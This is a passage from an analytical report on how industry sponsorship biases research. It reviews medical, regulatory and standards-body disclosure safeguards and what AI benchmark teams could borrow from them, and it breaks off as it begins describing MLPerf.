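The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than unsponsored studies do. The best evidence for it is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

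Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products worked and low on conclusions. It had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show a difference in either direction.

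The usual quality checks didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on random assignment and on keeping track of patients, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). A benchmark paper could likewise have clean code, repeated runs and proper error bars and still favour its sponsor.

The effect seems larger where researchers have more freedom, and benchmark teams have a lot of it. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) pooled medical reviews from 1998 to 2023 and found that sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times as likely to report a significant result that helped the sponsor. The difference was small in randomised trials. In observational studies, where researchers choose whom to compare and what to adjust for, sponsorship multiplied the odds of a significant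 result by 22.4. The size of that effect is hard to believe, since it would turn an even chance into 96%, but the direction makes sense.

A similar pattern has been found outside drug research, though in a very small sample. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by sweetener companies had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding.

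### Three ways to favour a sponsor

A company can test its drug against a placebo, or against too low a dose of a rival drug. Even if the trial is flawless and its result true, doctors won't know whether the new drug beats the best existing one. A benchmark team creates the same problem if it compares its sponsor's newest model with a rival's previous one, or runs the rival with a weaker scaffold. Unequal comparisons can also happen without a sponsor, as when the SWE-agent team gave only its own agent a worked example.

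Selective publication is harder to spot. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) notes that internal documents drug companies were forced to release in lawsuits showed selective reporting of favourable results. On Arena, a developer can do something similar by testing many private variants and releasing the best. A benchmark team could also build three sets of tasks and publish only the one its sponsor's model wins. If four models are equally good, the sponsor's has a one in four chance of winning any one set. Its chance of winning at least one of three is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%.

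The third way is favourable wording. Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98, six papers). In a benchmark paper, the authors might write that the sponsor's model "leads" GPQA Diamond by two points, even though that gap is smaller than the standard error of a single run.

A careful reader can catch generous wording by checking the results table and a weak comparison by reading the methods, but cannot find unpublished results by reading the paper.

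### Do companies just back winners?

Companies may pay for studies of products that already look good. A company that has seen poor early results is unlikely to pay for a large trial, while a public funder may pay for one because the answer is in doubt. Sponsored trials would then favour the product more often even if none were biased. Cochrane concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is stronger than its evidence allows, because nobody had assigned sponsors to studies at random.

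Sponsors do seem to choose carefully. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 17,000 articles from seven medical journals and found that those disclosing a conflict had over two and a half times as many citations as those disclosing none. Adjusting for the quality of the article and its authors narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The most likely reason for the gap is that drug companies seek out strong researchers. This evidence is about how companies choose researchers, not drugs, but a company that is careful about researchers is probably careful about drugs too.

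Funders' preference for promising drugs can't easily explain the mismatch between results and conclusions, though. A promising drug should produce good results, but that gives authors no reason to write a conclusion more favorable than their data. So selection probably accounts for some of the funding effect but not all of it. This argument rests on only six papers, and the upper end of their interval is close to 1.

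A company's choice of whom to fund can mislead people even when every researcher is honest. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. In their example, companies that made drugs for irregular heartbeat funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe. The money helped those scientists become prominent, and their methods spread.

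A company whose models are good at coding could skew which abilities get tested by paying for coding benchmarks. Each ranking might be sound, but the field would end up with many tests of what the company's models do well and few of what they do badly. A funding statement on each paper wouldn't reveal this. Somebody would have to list the benchmarks each company had paid for and compare them with the rest.

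### Evidence from technology research

Neither Cochrane nor Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared funded with unfunded AI benchmarks, so their work provides no estimate of the size of any funding effect on them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from examples, mostly from social media research. These are still useful because social media researchers also depend on the companies they study for money and access.

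Bak-Coleman and colleagues tried to estimate how often researchers fail to disclose their funding ties. Meta's research blog named more than 1,000 people who had received its grants or fellowships through open competitions. A search of OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. This suggests that many recipients don't disclose it, but it doesn't measure how many, because the first figure counts people, the second counts papers, and some recipients may have published nothing from the work. Several papers provide clearer evidence, since their authors acknowledged company money and then declared that they had no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues attributed this to the field's habits rather than deliberate concealment.

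They also show that the choice of statistical threshold can decide whether a result counts as a finding. In one internal study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted any result with a p-value below 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.) A later collaboration between Meta and academics studied the 2020 US election and estimated that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, which would have met the well-being study's threshold, but the team reported no significant effect.

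The correction was good practice, and the two studies had different authors, so this doesn't prove that anyone acted improperly. But a benchmark team has the same freedom if it waits until it has seen the scores to decide whether a three-point gap counts as a tie. It could avoid the problem by publishing its rule for ties before it sees the scores.

The election study had a second weakness. Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content on its platforms during the study period, and the researchers' original papers didn't mention them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution. An AI company could similarly distort a benchmark's results by giving the benchmark team's account special treatment.

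### Do readers believe sponsored results less?

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether doctors discount sponsored trials. According to NEJM Clinician, 269 American specialists in internal medicine read summaries of invented trials of drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary named no funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

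The doctors could tell strong methods from weak ones, but Barrios and colleagues report that the doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug tested in a company-funded trial as one tested in an NIH-funded trial. They discounted company-funded trials even when the trials were large and well designed. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, this discounting worried Kesselheim's team, who thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding.

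Two European experiments did not find the same discount. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues gave 354 French general practitioners a summary of a real company-funded trial. Some versions had no funding statement, some named the sponsor, and some also listed the authors' conflicts. Listing both lowered confidence by 0.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale compared with listing neither, with an interval from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4. The study was only large enough to detect a big effect, so it could have missed a modest one.

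Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists a survey with a summary of an invented drug trial, and 395 completed it. Those who saw a company funding statement rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10, and those who didn't rated it at 4.76, which is no real difference. The psychiatrists didn't discount the trial for its funding, even though they strongly agreed that a drug company can influence results, with an average score of 8.0 out of 10.

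The results may differ partly because the experiments presented the funding differently. Each doctor in Kesselheim's experiment read three summaries whose funding statements could differ, which may have made the statements stand out. The French and Dutch doctors each read one summary.

Barrios and colleagues told economists and members of the American public that their survey was about conflicts of interest, asked how far they believed a finding, then revealed a conflict and asked again. Trust fell by 28% on average. A consulting fee of $10,000 lowered trust by 37%, and one of $1 million lowered it by only 44%. The company's control over the research mattered more than the size of the payment. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied the data and kept a right to review the paper, but rose by 12% when it waived that right. A benchmark team that wants readers to believe its results should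 therefore worry more about a sponsor's right to review them than about the size of the grant.

Barrios and colleagues also estimated that readers value a paper with a conflict 39% less than one without. Learning of a conflict lowers a paper's value by only 28% because readers already suspect some papers before they see any disclosure. Suppose a paper without a conflict is worth 1, a paper with one is worth 0.61, and readers expect 39% of papers to have one, the share Barrios and colleagues found in the *American Economic Review*. A paper with no statement either way is then worth the weighted average, 0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.61, or about 0.85. Learning of a conflict lowers its value from 0.85 to 0.61, a fall of 28%.

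On the same assumptions, a paper by authors without conflicts of interest loses 15% of its value because readers can't tell it apart from papers by authors who have them. A benchmark team that takes no company support therefore has a good reason to say so.

Readers discount research with funding ties less in practice than they do in surveys. Leuz and colleagues studied researchers who disclosed a conflict for the first time after journals tightened their rules around 2001. Citations to those researchers' earlier articles then fell by up to 7%, compared with similar authors who disclosed nothing. The effect on the articles that carried the disclosures may have been larger. But they also cite an experiment in emergency medicine in which disclosures made no difference to peer reviewers. A funding note on a separate page of a leaderboard's website will probably change few readers' minds.

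### How disclosure affects the people who disclose

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person with the conflict, sometimes for the worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The 147 students were either advisers, who could examine each jar closely, or estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high.

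The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those whose conflict was printed under their advice $24.16. Estimators who saw the warning moved about $2.50 further from the advice, which didn't make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration. Their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

The same three researchers proposed two reasons in a follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). An adviser may exaggerate more because he expects the listener to discount what he says. He may also feel free to exaggerate because he has given fair warning, an effect they call moral licensing.

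Cain acknowledged a flaw in the coin experiment. Most people underestimated the value of the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value by accident. He therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of real houses, which advisers estimated fairly accurately. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand, about $255,000.

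Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, got the same result with a grid of dots, then let advisers turn down the payment that created the conflict. When nobody would know, 63% of advisers accepted it, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. Advice became more accurate on average, and the share of listeners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when listeners get feedback or can punish bad advice, or when professional norms are strong. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed these experiments and argued that most of them made it unrealistically easy to see that an adviser was lying. In real life, the adviser usually believes the advice, and nobody can prove otherwise. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the distinction between lying and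 sincere but biased advice is sensible.

Outsiders can check some benchmark claims but not others. Rerunning a public benchmark can expose a false score, much as feedback exposed the liars in the laboratory, but outsiders can't rerun a held-out set. Even when every question is public, nobody can prove that a team chose chemistry questions over physics questions to please a sponsor. Benchmark teams also have a reputation to protect, unlike the coin-jar advisers, who were strangers and would never need the listener's trust again. That may not be enough to make mandatory disclosure safe. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a later coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse.

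### What disclosure can do on its own

Disclosure should work best against ties that a team can refuse. A professor who has to list consulting fees on the leaderboard may decide not to take them, and a team may pay for its own tokens instead of accepting $1,000 in credits. Disclosure will do less about early access to unreleased models, which a team can't get anywhere else.

Disclosure also helps readers distinguish between teams, if they believe the statements. Only 2% of the economists in Barrios and colleagues' survey thought academic economists disclosed their conflicts properly. A benchmark team's statement would be more convincing if it included terms that somebody could check, such as whether the sponsor saw the questions, chose the rival models or read the results before publication.

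Readers can't tell from a funding statement how far to adjust a score. Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 describes how often sponsored studies report favorable results, not how far any one of them is wrong. If a team reports 62% for its sponsor's model, a reader can't work out from the funding statement whether an independent team would have found 62% or 58%. Marking down every sponsored score would be unfair to the sound ones, though readers who ignore funding will sometimes believe a biased score.

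Cain and Banker warn that people may rely on disclosure instead of reducing conflicts, and think this may matter more than any of the psychological effects. A benchmark team could easily make that mistake, because writing a funding statement takes a few minutes, while getting another group to rerun the sponsor's model takes money and time. Of the two, only the rerun can show that the score is wrong.

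## Disclosure in clinical trials

Medicine supplements funding statements with other safeguards, each of which covers something the others miss. A researcher who runs a drug trial in the United States may have to report the same payment to a journal, a university and the drug's maker, while the maker reports it separately to the government. Other rules limit what a sponsor can do with the results.

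Suppose Dr Marsh, a cardiologist at an American university, leads one of ten hospital sites testing a new blood pressure drug. The drug's maker funds most of the trial, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for the rest. Ten months ago the company paid Marsh a $6,000 consulting fee, and she owns $20,000 of its publicly traded stock.

### What authors tell journals

When Marsh submits her results to a leading medical journal, she will probably fill in a form designed by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose member journals all require it. The form's 13 items include grants, consulting fees, patents, stock, and gifts of equipment or services. ICMJE asks authors to list all support for the study, no matter when they received it, and other ties from the past 36 months. The form sets no minimum amount. Marsh must name the company under both consulting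 fees and stock, but she doesn't have to give figures, so readers won't learn whether her fee was $600 or $60,000.

The form also covers ties to a company's competitors. An author writing about high blood pressure should declare ties to every maker of blood pressure drugs, including those whose products the paper doesn't mention. Authors once had to decide for themselves which ties might look like conflicts. *A Disclosure Form for Work Submitted to Medical Journals* (2020) explains that the editors were replacing that judgement with a checklist, partly to prevent omissions, and leaving readers to decide which ties mattered.

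The article should also describe the funder's role. Under ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, authors state whether the funder helped design the study, collect or interpret the data, or write the report, and whether it restricted publication. If it did none of these, they say so. They also describe their own access to the data. Readers most need this information, since Barrios and colleagues found that a sponsor's control over research lowered trust more than the size of its payment did.

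ICMJE treats deliberate omissions as misconduct but leaves enforcement to the journals. Authors send their forms to the journal, and ICMJE's *Disclosure Forms* says the committee never receives them. The committee also doesn't check how journals apply its rules, according to Teixeira da Silva and Daly (2023). They criticised journals for using a version of the form that ICMJE had replaced in 2021. If Marsh left the company off her form, the editor might never find out.

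### What universities and regulators check

Because NIH pays for part of the trial, Marsh must also report to her university. The rule, 42 CFR Part 50 Subpart F (current text on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers research funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes NIH. An investigator must report a tie to a publicly traded company if its payments to her over the past 12 months, plus the current value of her stock in it, come to more than $5,000. Her spouse's and dependent children's interests count toward the total. Marsh's total is $26,000.

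For a private company, the payment threshold is the same, but stock of any value counts. The look-back period is much shorter than the journals'. If Marsh owned no stock and had received her fee 13 months ago, she would have nothing to report to the university but would still have to list the fee on the journal form.

A university official then decides whether the interest could "directly and significantly affect" the research. If it could, the university must have a plan for managing the conflict before it spends any of the grant. It might tell Marsh to sell her stock, or have a colleague with no ties to the company assess her patients. It must also publish her name, her role, the company and the value of her interest on a website, or provide them within five business days of a request. It can give the value as a range, which in her case would be $20,000 to $40,000. She has to update her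 disclosure every year, and within 30 days of acquiring a new interest.

If Marsh hid a conflict, the university would have 120 days after establishing the breach to review whether the conflict had biased the research. The government can suspend funding. In a drug trial, it can also require the university to make her disclose the conflict whenever she presents the results and request an addendum to earlier presentations.

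The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, has a separate rule for trials that companies submit as evidence. eCFR's *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998) sets much higher thresholds, which haven't risen since. A company must report payments of more than $25,000 to an investigator, beyond the cost of the trial, and an investigator's holdings of more than $50,000 in its publicly traded stock. Both limits apply during the trial and for a year afterwards. Marsh's fee and stock fall below them, so the company can certify that she has nothing to disclose. It would have to report any patent she held on the drug, any stake in a privately held sponsor, and any payment that depended on the trial's outcome, regardless of the amount.

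The FDA can refuse to consider an application that lacks information about its investigators' financial interests. It also considers the trial's design, because an investigator's stock matters less when she doesn't know which patients got the drug or when somebody else measures the results. If a conflict still looks serious, the agency can audit the data, ask for another study or disregard the trial.

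The FDA can also ask how much one investigator's data affected the result. Suppose an investigator named Marsh owned $60,000 of stock in the trial's sponsor, and the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points across ten sites of equal size. If the drop was 7.8 points without her site, any bias from her stock could explain very little of the benefit.

Neither rule fully covers gifts to a laboratory. The university rule covers an investigator's personal income and holdings, so free computing for her laboratory wouldn't count towards the $5,000. The FDA rule counts a sponsor's support for her other work, including equipment and grants paid to the university, but not the costs of the trial itself. This resembles the distinction between tokens METR uses to test a supplier's own model and tokens it uses for general engineering.

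### Payments as companies report them

The disclosures described so far depend on Marsh reporting her own interests accurately. Open Payments, a public database run by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, instead gets its information from drug and device companies, which US law requires to report payments and other transfers of value to doctors. According to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, the database covers transfers worth more than $10. Anyone could look up Marsh's $6,000 fee and compare it with her journal form.

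Her stock wouldn't appear in the database, because the law exempts publicly traded shares. The database covers physicians, some other clinicians such as physician assistants, and teaching hospitals, so a fee paid to the trial's statistician wouldn't appear either, unless the statistician was also a clinician.

CMS published 17.07 million Open Payments records for 2025, worth $14.67 billion. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* divides the total into $9.50 billion for research, $1.25 billion in ownership and investment interests, and $3.92 billion for other company payments, such as consulting fees. The data cover 667,898 physicians. Most outside studies have looked at the non-research payments. Su, Hammadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators* that research payments have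 received less attention even though they are worth the most.

Researchers have used the database to check what doctors disclose. One surgical society requires authors to disclose ties to industry (Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky, 2025, *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*). *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* compared disclosures at the society's 2023 and 2024 meetings with the payments that companies had reported. Of the 683 authors compared, 82 had significant ties but disclosed nothing. The paper presents this as a 12% failure rate and concludes that most authors disclosed properly.

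That figure overstates disclosure because it includes hundreds of authors who had no significant ties to disclose. Only 165 authors had such ties, and about half of them (82) disclosed nothing. Another 37 disclosed some ties but left out a company that had paid them. The remaining 46, or 28% of the 165, seem to have given a complete list.

Some of the missing payments may have been small or irrelevant to the talk. The researchers also had to exclude more than half of the meetings' 1,588 authors. Presenters at a surgical meeting may be less careful than researchers reporting a major drug trial. Even so, the study shows that a disclosure rule can fail about half the time among people who know the payments are public.

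Publishing companies' payments to doctors doesn't necessarily change behaviour. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest* reports mixed evidence on whether Open Payments, the US federal database, has affected what companies pay. Earlier databases run by US states led to almost no switching from brand-name drugs to generics. Many other countries leave disclosure to industry associations and often let doctors opt out. In the UK, companies name the recipients of only an estimated 55% of transfers.

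### Registration and missing results

Disclosing all of Marsh's finances wouldn't reveal whether she had picked the most flattering result. If a trial tests a useless drug on ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Registration makes this kind of choice visible. Before enrolling patients, the sponsor registers the trial and its main outcome in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. ICMJE's member journals require this as a condition of publication. If the sponsor registers blood pressure at 12 weeks as the main outcome and the paper emphasises a better result at six weeks, readers can see the change.

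The registry also shows which trials have never reported results. A 2007 law requires sponsors and some investigators to submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of the trial's end (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, 2026). In April 2026, FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law and past their deadline had no results there. It had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

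Some of the 3,000 trials had public funding, so companies aren't responsible for all the missing results. Researchers may also have published some of those results in journals. But the missing results could still greatly distort the public record. Suppose 100 trials finish and half find that the drug works. If 30 go unreported at random, about half of the remaining 70 will be favourable. If all 30 are failures, 50 of the remaining 70 will be favourable, or 71%. The FDA accuses companies of often suppressing unfavourable results, but its 29.6% figure doesn't measure how many of the missing results were unfavourable.

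The FDA has hardly used the heavy penalties that the law allows. It can fine an offender up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. But McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* reports 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, only eight formal notices of noncompliance and no fines. The agency has since sent more letters, and Duchesnay and Addex received theirs in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

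Studies that the FDA asks for when it approves a drug have a better record. RAPS's *Study* (2026) describes research published in July that found companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and had published the great majority of the results. That research also counted results published outside ClinicalTrials.gov, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the FDA's. Companies may also be more diligent when the regulator is waiting for a particular study.

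### Contracts and monitoring committees

Researchers can publish unfavourable results only if their contracts let them, and some sponsors have reserved the right to block publication. In 2001, ICMJE's *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* declared that its editors would not publish studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. It called for contracts that give researchers a substantial say in the trial's design, access to the raw data, responsibility for the analysis, and the right to publish.

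A Duke University team surveyed academic medical centres soon afterwards and found that, at the median centre, only 1% of contracts for multi-hospital trials guaranteed authors independent access to all the data, according to Duke Health. The figure was 50% at centres that coordinated such trials. Most contracts gave researchers the data from their own site, but that isn't enough to check a trial's result. If Marsh's hospital treated 40 of the trial's 400 patients, she could confirm the company's figures for those 40 but would have to trust the company about the other 360.

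The Duke figures are more than 20 years old and may not describe today's contracts. The editors still thought the problem needed attention in January 2026, when ICMJE (2026) added that research agreements should expressly guarantee authors access to the data. When academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and been able to take part in the analysis. Journals may ask to see the contract in confidence, so Marsh's university can argue in negotiations that a veto could keep both it and the company from publishing in a leading journal.

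Large trials often also have a data monitoring committee, made up of experts from outside the research team who review the results as they accumulate. They can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is causing harm or is clearly working. The committee exists mainly to protect patients, but it also keeps interim results away from people who might be tempted to act on them. If Marsh's company could check the results at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as they reached the 5% significance level, a useless drug would pass about 14% of the time. To prevent this, monitoring committees use stricter thresholds for early looks.

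NIH has required such committees for multi-site trials that might put participants at risk. A draft policy of 2 November 2026 would drop the automatic requirement for all late-stage (Phase 3) or multi-site trials, according to Harvard Medical School. Researchers would instead need a monitoring plan suited to the study's risk, and this requirement would extend to all clinical research NIH supports. NIH is accepting comments until 6 January 2027.

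### What benchmark teams can borrow

Benchmark teams could easily adopt a look-back period, and three years seems more suitable than one because a researcher's ties to a former employer can last longer than a year. Some journals look back further. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, uses 48 months, as Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The FDA's extra year after a study ends would also suit benchmark teams, since a student may score a company's model in March and accept a job there in September.

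The medical rules on competitors fit benchmarks even better than they fit drugs, because lowering one model's score raises its rivals in the ranking. Bak-Coleman describes a policy of two American heart associations that counts a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant. A guideline panel member with such a tie may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. On the same principle, *ProgramBench* had a relevant tie through its authors at Meta, even though it didn't test a Meta model.

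A benchmark team could describe its funder's role, including any access to the questions, in a few sentences. Epoch could not have published such a statement with FrontierMath in November 2024 because its contract kept it from naming OpenAI. A publisher that required the statement would have forced Epoch and OpenAI to change the contract or delay publication. But benchmark teams usually post their papers online themselves, so no editor can require a statement from them.

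Registration would probably do the most good. Before running any models, a team can publish a dated plan listing its tasks, prompts, scoring rule, number of runs and models. It will sometimes have to depart from the plan, for instance when a new model needs a higher token limit, but it can amend the plan, as trial sponsors amend their registrations, and record the reason.

A registry would also show which results are missing. The FDA could calculate its 29.6% figure only because ClinicalTrials.gov lists trials that haven't reported results. AI models have no such list, so Singh and colleagues had to work out for themselves how many private variants companies had tested on Arena.

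Benchmark teams would struggle to reproduce Open Payments on their own, because its value comes from having companies' reports as well as researchers' disclosures. AI companies could help by publishing the credits and grants they give to each university group. Meta has done part of this by publishing a list of its grant winners.

Other medical safeguards, such as ethics review, monitoring committees and federal penalties, are justified because a bad drug trial can injure its participants. A bad benchmark may mislead a buyer or a regulator, but it doesn't harm the models being tested. A benchmark team has little need for a standing committee to monitor results as they arrive. It can get much of the same protection by fixing the number of runs in advance and hiding the models' names from whoever grades the answers.

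Unlike benchmark teams, medical regulators also have legal power over companies. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, so the agency can demand financial disclosure forms and reject a trial it doesn't trust. An AI company that dislikes a benchmark's rules can advertise its score on another one.

Universities with Public Health Service grants must train investigators at least every four years, review their financial interests, monitor plans for managing conflicts of interest, and keep records for at least three years after the final spending report. That would be too much work for most benchmark teams, such as one with two professors and four students. But any American university with an NIH grant already has an official who reviews researchers' financial interests, and the federal rule allows universities to adopt stricter policies. A benchmark team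 could ask that official to review its members' ties to AI companies, even if the benchmark had no federal funding.

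## Balance and open objection in standards bodies and benchmark consortia

Standards bodies expect participants to have financial interests. Most of the people who know enough to write a standard for network cables, for example, work for companies that make or buy them, and those companies pay them to attend. Standards bodies therefore can't do what medicine tries to do, which is keep people with financial ties away from the decisions those ties could affect. Instead, they ask participants to say whom they represent, try to stop any one group from controlling the result, and give those who disagree with it a way to object. Some computing benchmarks work in much the same way, with rival companies checking one another's scores.

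### Limits on any one group

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write US national standards and sets the procedures they must follow. Under these procedures, anyone with a direct and material interest in a standard has the right to state a position, have it considered and appeal (ANSI, 2025).

Each committee sorts its members into interest categories and must consider at least three: producers, users and general interest. By ANSI's traditional test, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority of the seats on any other committee. Members must also disclose funding from other organisations, which may change their category. If a chipmaker paid for a professor to attend, the committee might count the professor as a producer.

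The one-third limit makes sense alongside ANSI's example of a voting rule, which requires a majority of members to return a ballot and at least two-thirds of those voting to approve. On a 12-seat safety committee, producers could hold four seats. If all four opposed a draft and the other eight supported it, it would pass with exactly two-thirds. On other 12-seat committees, producers could hold six seats, and five votes against would be enough to block a draft. The six producers could also pass a draft with only their own votes if one other member abstained and the remaining five didn't return their ballots, because abstentions count towards turnout but not towards the two-thirds.

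These limits are less strict than they appear. When a committee is out of balance, ANSI requires its organisers to seek out the missing groups, but those groups may not join. Nobody has to test whether one group dominated the work unless an interested party complains in writing. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) note in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* that "balance" has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in very different ways.

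ANSI's rules require the organisation writing a standard to try to resolve each objection and give the objector a written answer with reasons. If they can't agree, all the committee's members see the objection and can change their votes. Anyone harmed by a procedural failure can appeal. ANSI also audits the organisations it accredits. If one refuses to correct a fault, ANSI can withdraw the accreditation and its approval of the affected standards. A company that objects to an academic team's scoring script can usually only email the team, with no guarantee of a reply.

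### Declaring backers and patents

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes the standard behind Wi-Fi, asks participants in its standards work to name both an employer and an affiliation. The IEEE Standards Association's *Disclosures of Affiliation* defines an affiliation as any person or organisation that has supported or will support someone's participation, financially or materially. A consultant might name her own firm as her employer and a client as her affiliation. Both go into the minutes. People who don't disclose can't vote. A false declaration can lead to suspension from all IEEE standards work, and the penalties can extend to the employer.

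A useful test for material support in IEEE's guidance is whether a person's "continued work is probably dependent on taking an agreeable position". A professor who has to ask a model developer for new credits every year could apply the same test. It relies on people judging themselves honestly, but it does prompt them to consider future support as well as past support.

Declaring an affiliation doesn't oblige anyone to be neutral. Under IEEE's *Standards Board Bylaws*, participants in some projects act as individuals, based on their own qualifications and experience, while in others they represent companies and may follow instructions. Everyone knows which arrangement applies, whereas readers of a benchmark paper can't tell whether a co-author from a ranked company used personal judgement or did what a manager wanted.

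The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, also has rules on patents. An engineer could persuade a working group to adopt a method that her employer has patented, and the employer could then charge everyone who uses the standard. *Intellectual Property Rights in IETF Technology* (Bradner and Contreras, 2017) requires participants to disclose patents and patent applications that they believe may apply to the technology under discussion, if they, their employer or their sponsor own or profit from them. They must do so as soon as reasonably possible, even when somebody else proposed the technology.

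Working group participants don't have to search for patents, but they are responsible for what someone in their job would reasonably know, so an employer can't avoid the disclosure rule by deliberately keeping its engineers ignorant. The group can still adopt a technology after a patent on it is disclosed, if the technology is good enough to justify the cost of a licence.

The IETF requires participants to identify, as far as they can, the patent and the document it affects. It accepts a general statement that patents may exist only if the owner promises to license them all free of charge. Few benchmark papers are this specific, and even the fairly detailed statement in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* doesn't make clear what the companies' money was for.

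The IETF tells people who can't disclose a patent to stay out of the relevant work, unless they know their employer or sponsor will disclose it for them. Under a similar rule for benchmarks, Epoch would have had to either get OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder before starting on FrontierMath or turn the project down.

### Laboratories that depend on their customers

Commercial testing laboratories have the same problem as Arena, because the companies whose products they test often pay them. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to be impartial. It defines impartiality as "presence of objectivity", meaning that a laboratory either has no conflicts of interest or has resolved them so that they don't harm its work. ACCREDIA (2022), Italy's accreditation body, points out that the definition leaves out the word "independence", which appears in a related standard.

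The laboratory must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality. It has to keep looking for risks, including those from its owners, contracts, finances and staff, and show how it removes or reduces each one.

ACCREDIA's guidance applies this clause to particular cases. ACCREDIA accepts a laboratory that earns much of its revenue from a few customers, and even one whose main client owns a large share of it, as long as the laboratory has analysed the risk. A manufacturer's own laboratory can usually test other companies' products, with precautions such as anonymous samples. But ACCREDIA doesn't accept a laboratory that changes its corporate structure without updating its risk analysis. It also rejects one that ignores the risks in how it takes samples, because sampling strongly affects the result.

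A risk analysis suits benchmark teams that can't avoid company support. A team could explain how it keeps sponsors out of the choice of tasks, which affects a benchmark much as sampling affects a laboratory test. It could also review its risks whenever it gains a sponsor or, like Chatbot Arena, becomes a company. But a risk analysis can easily become a form that nobody reads, so much depends on the inspectors.

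### How MLPerf's competitors check one another

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that rank computer systems by how fast they train and run AI models. Researchers from Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley helped start it in 2018 with engineers from Google and Baidu, and the consortium MLCommons now runs it.

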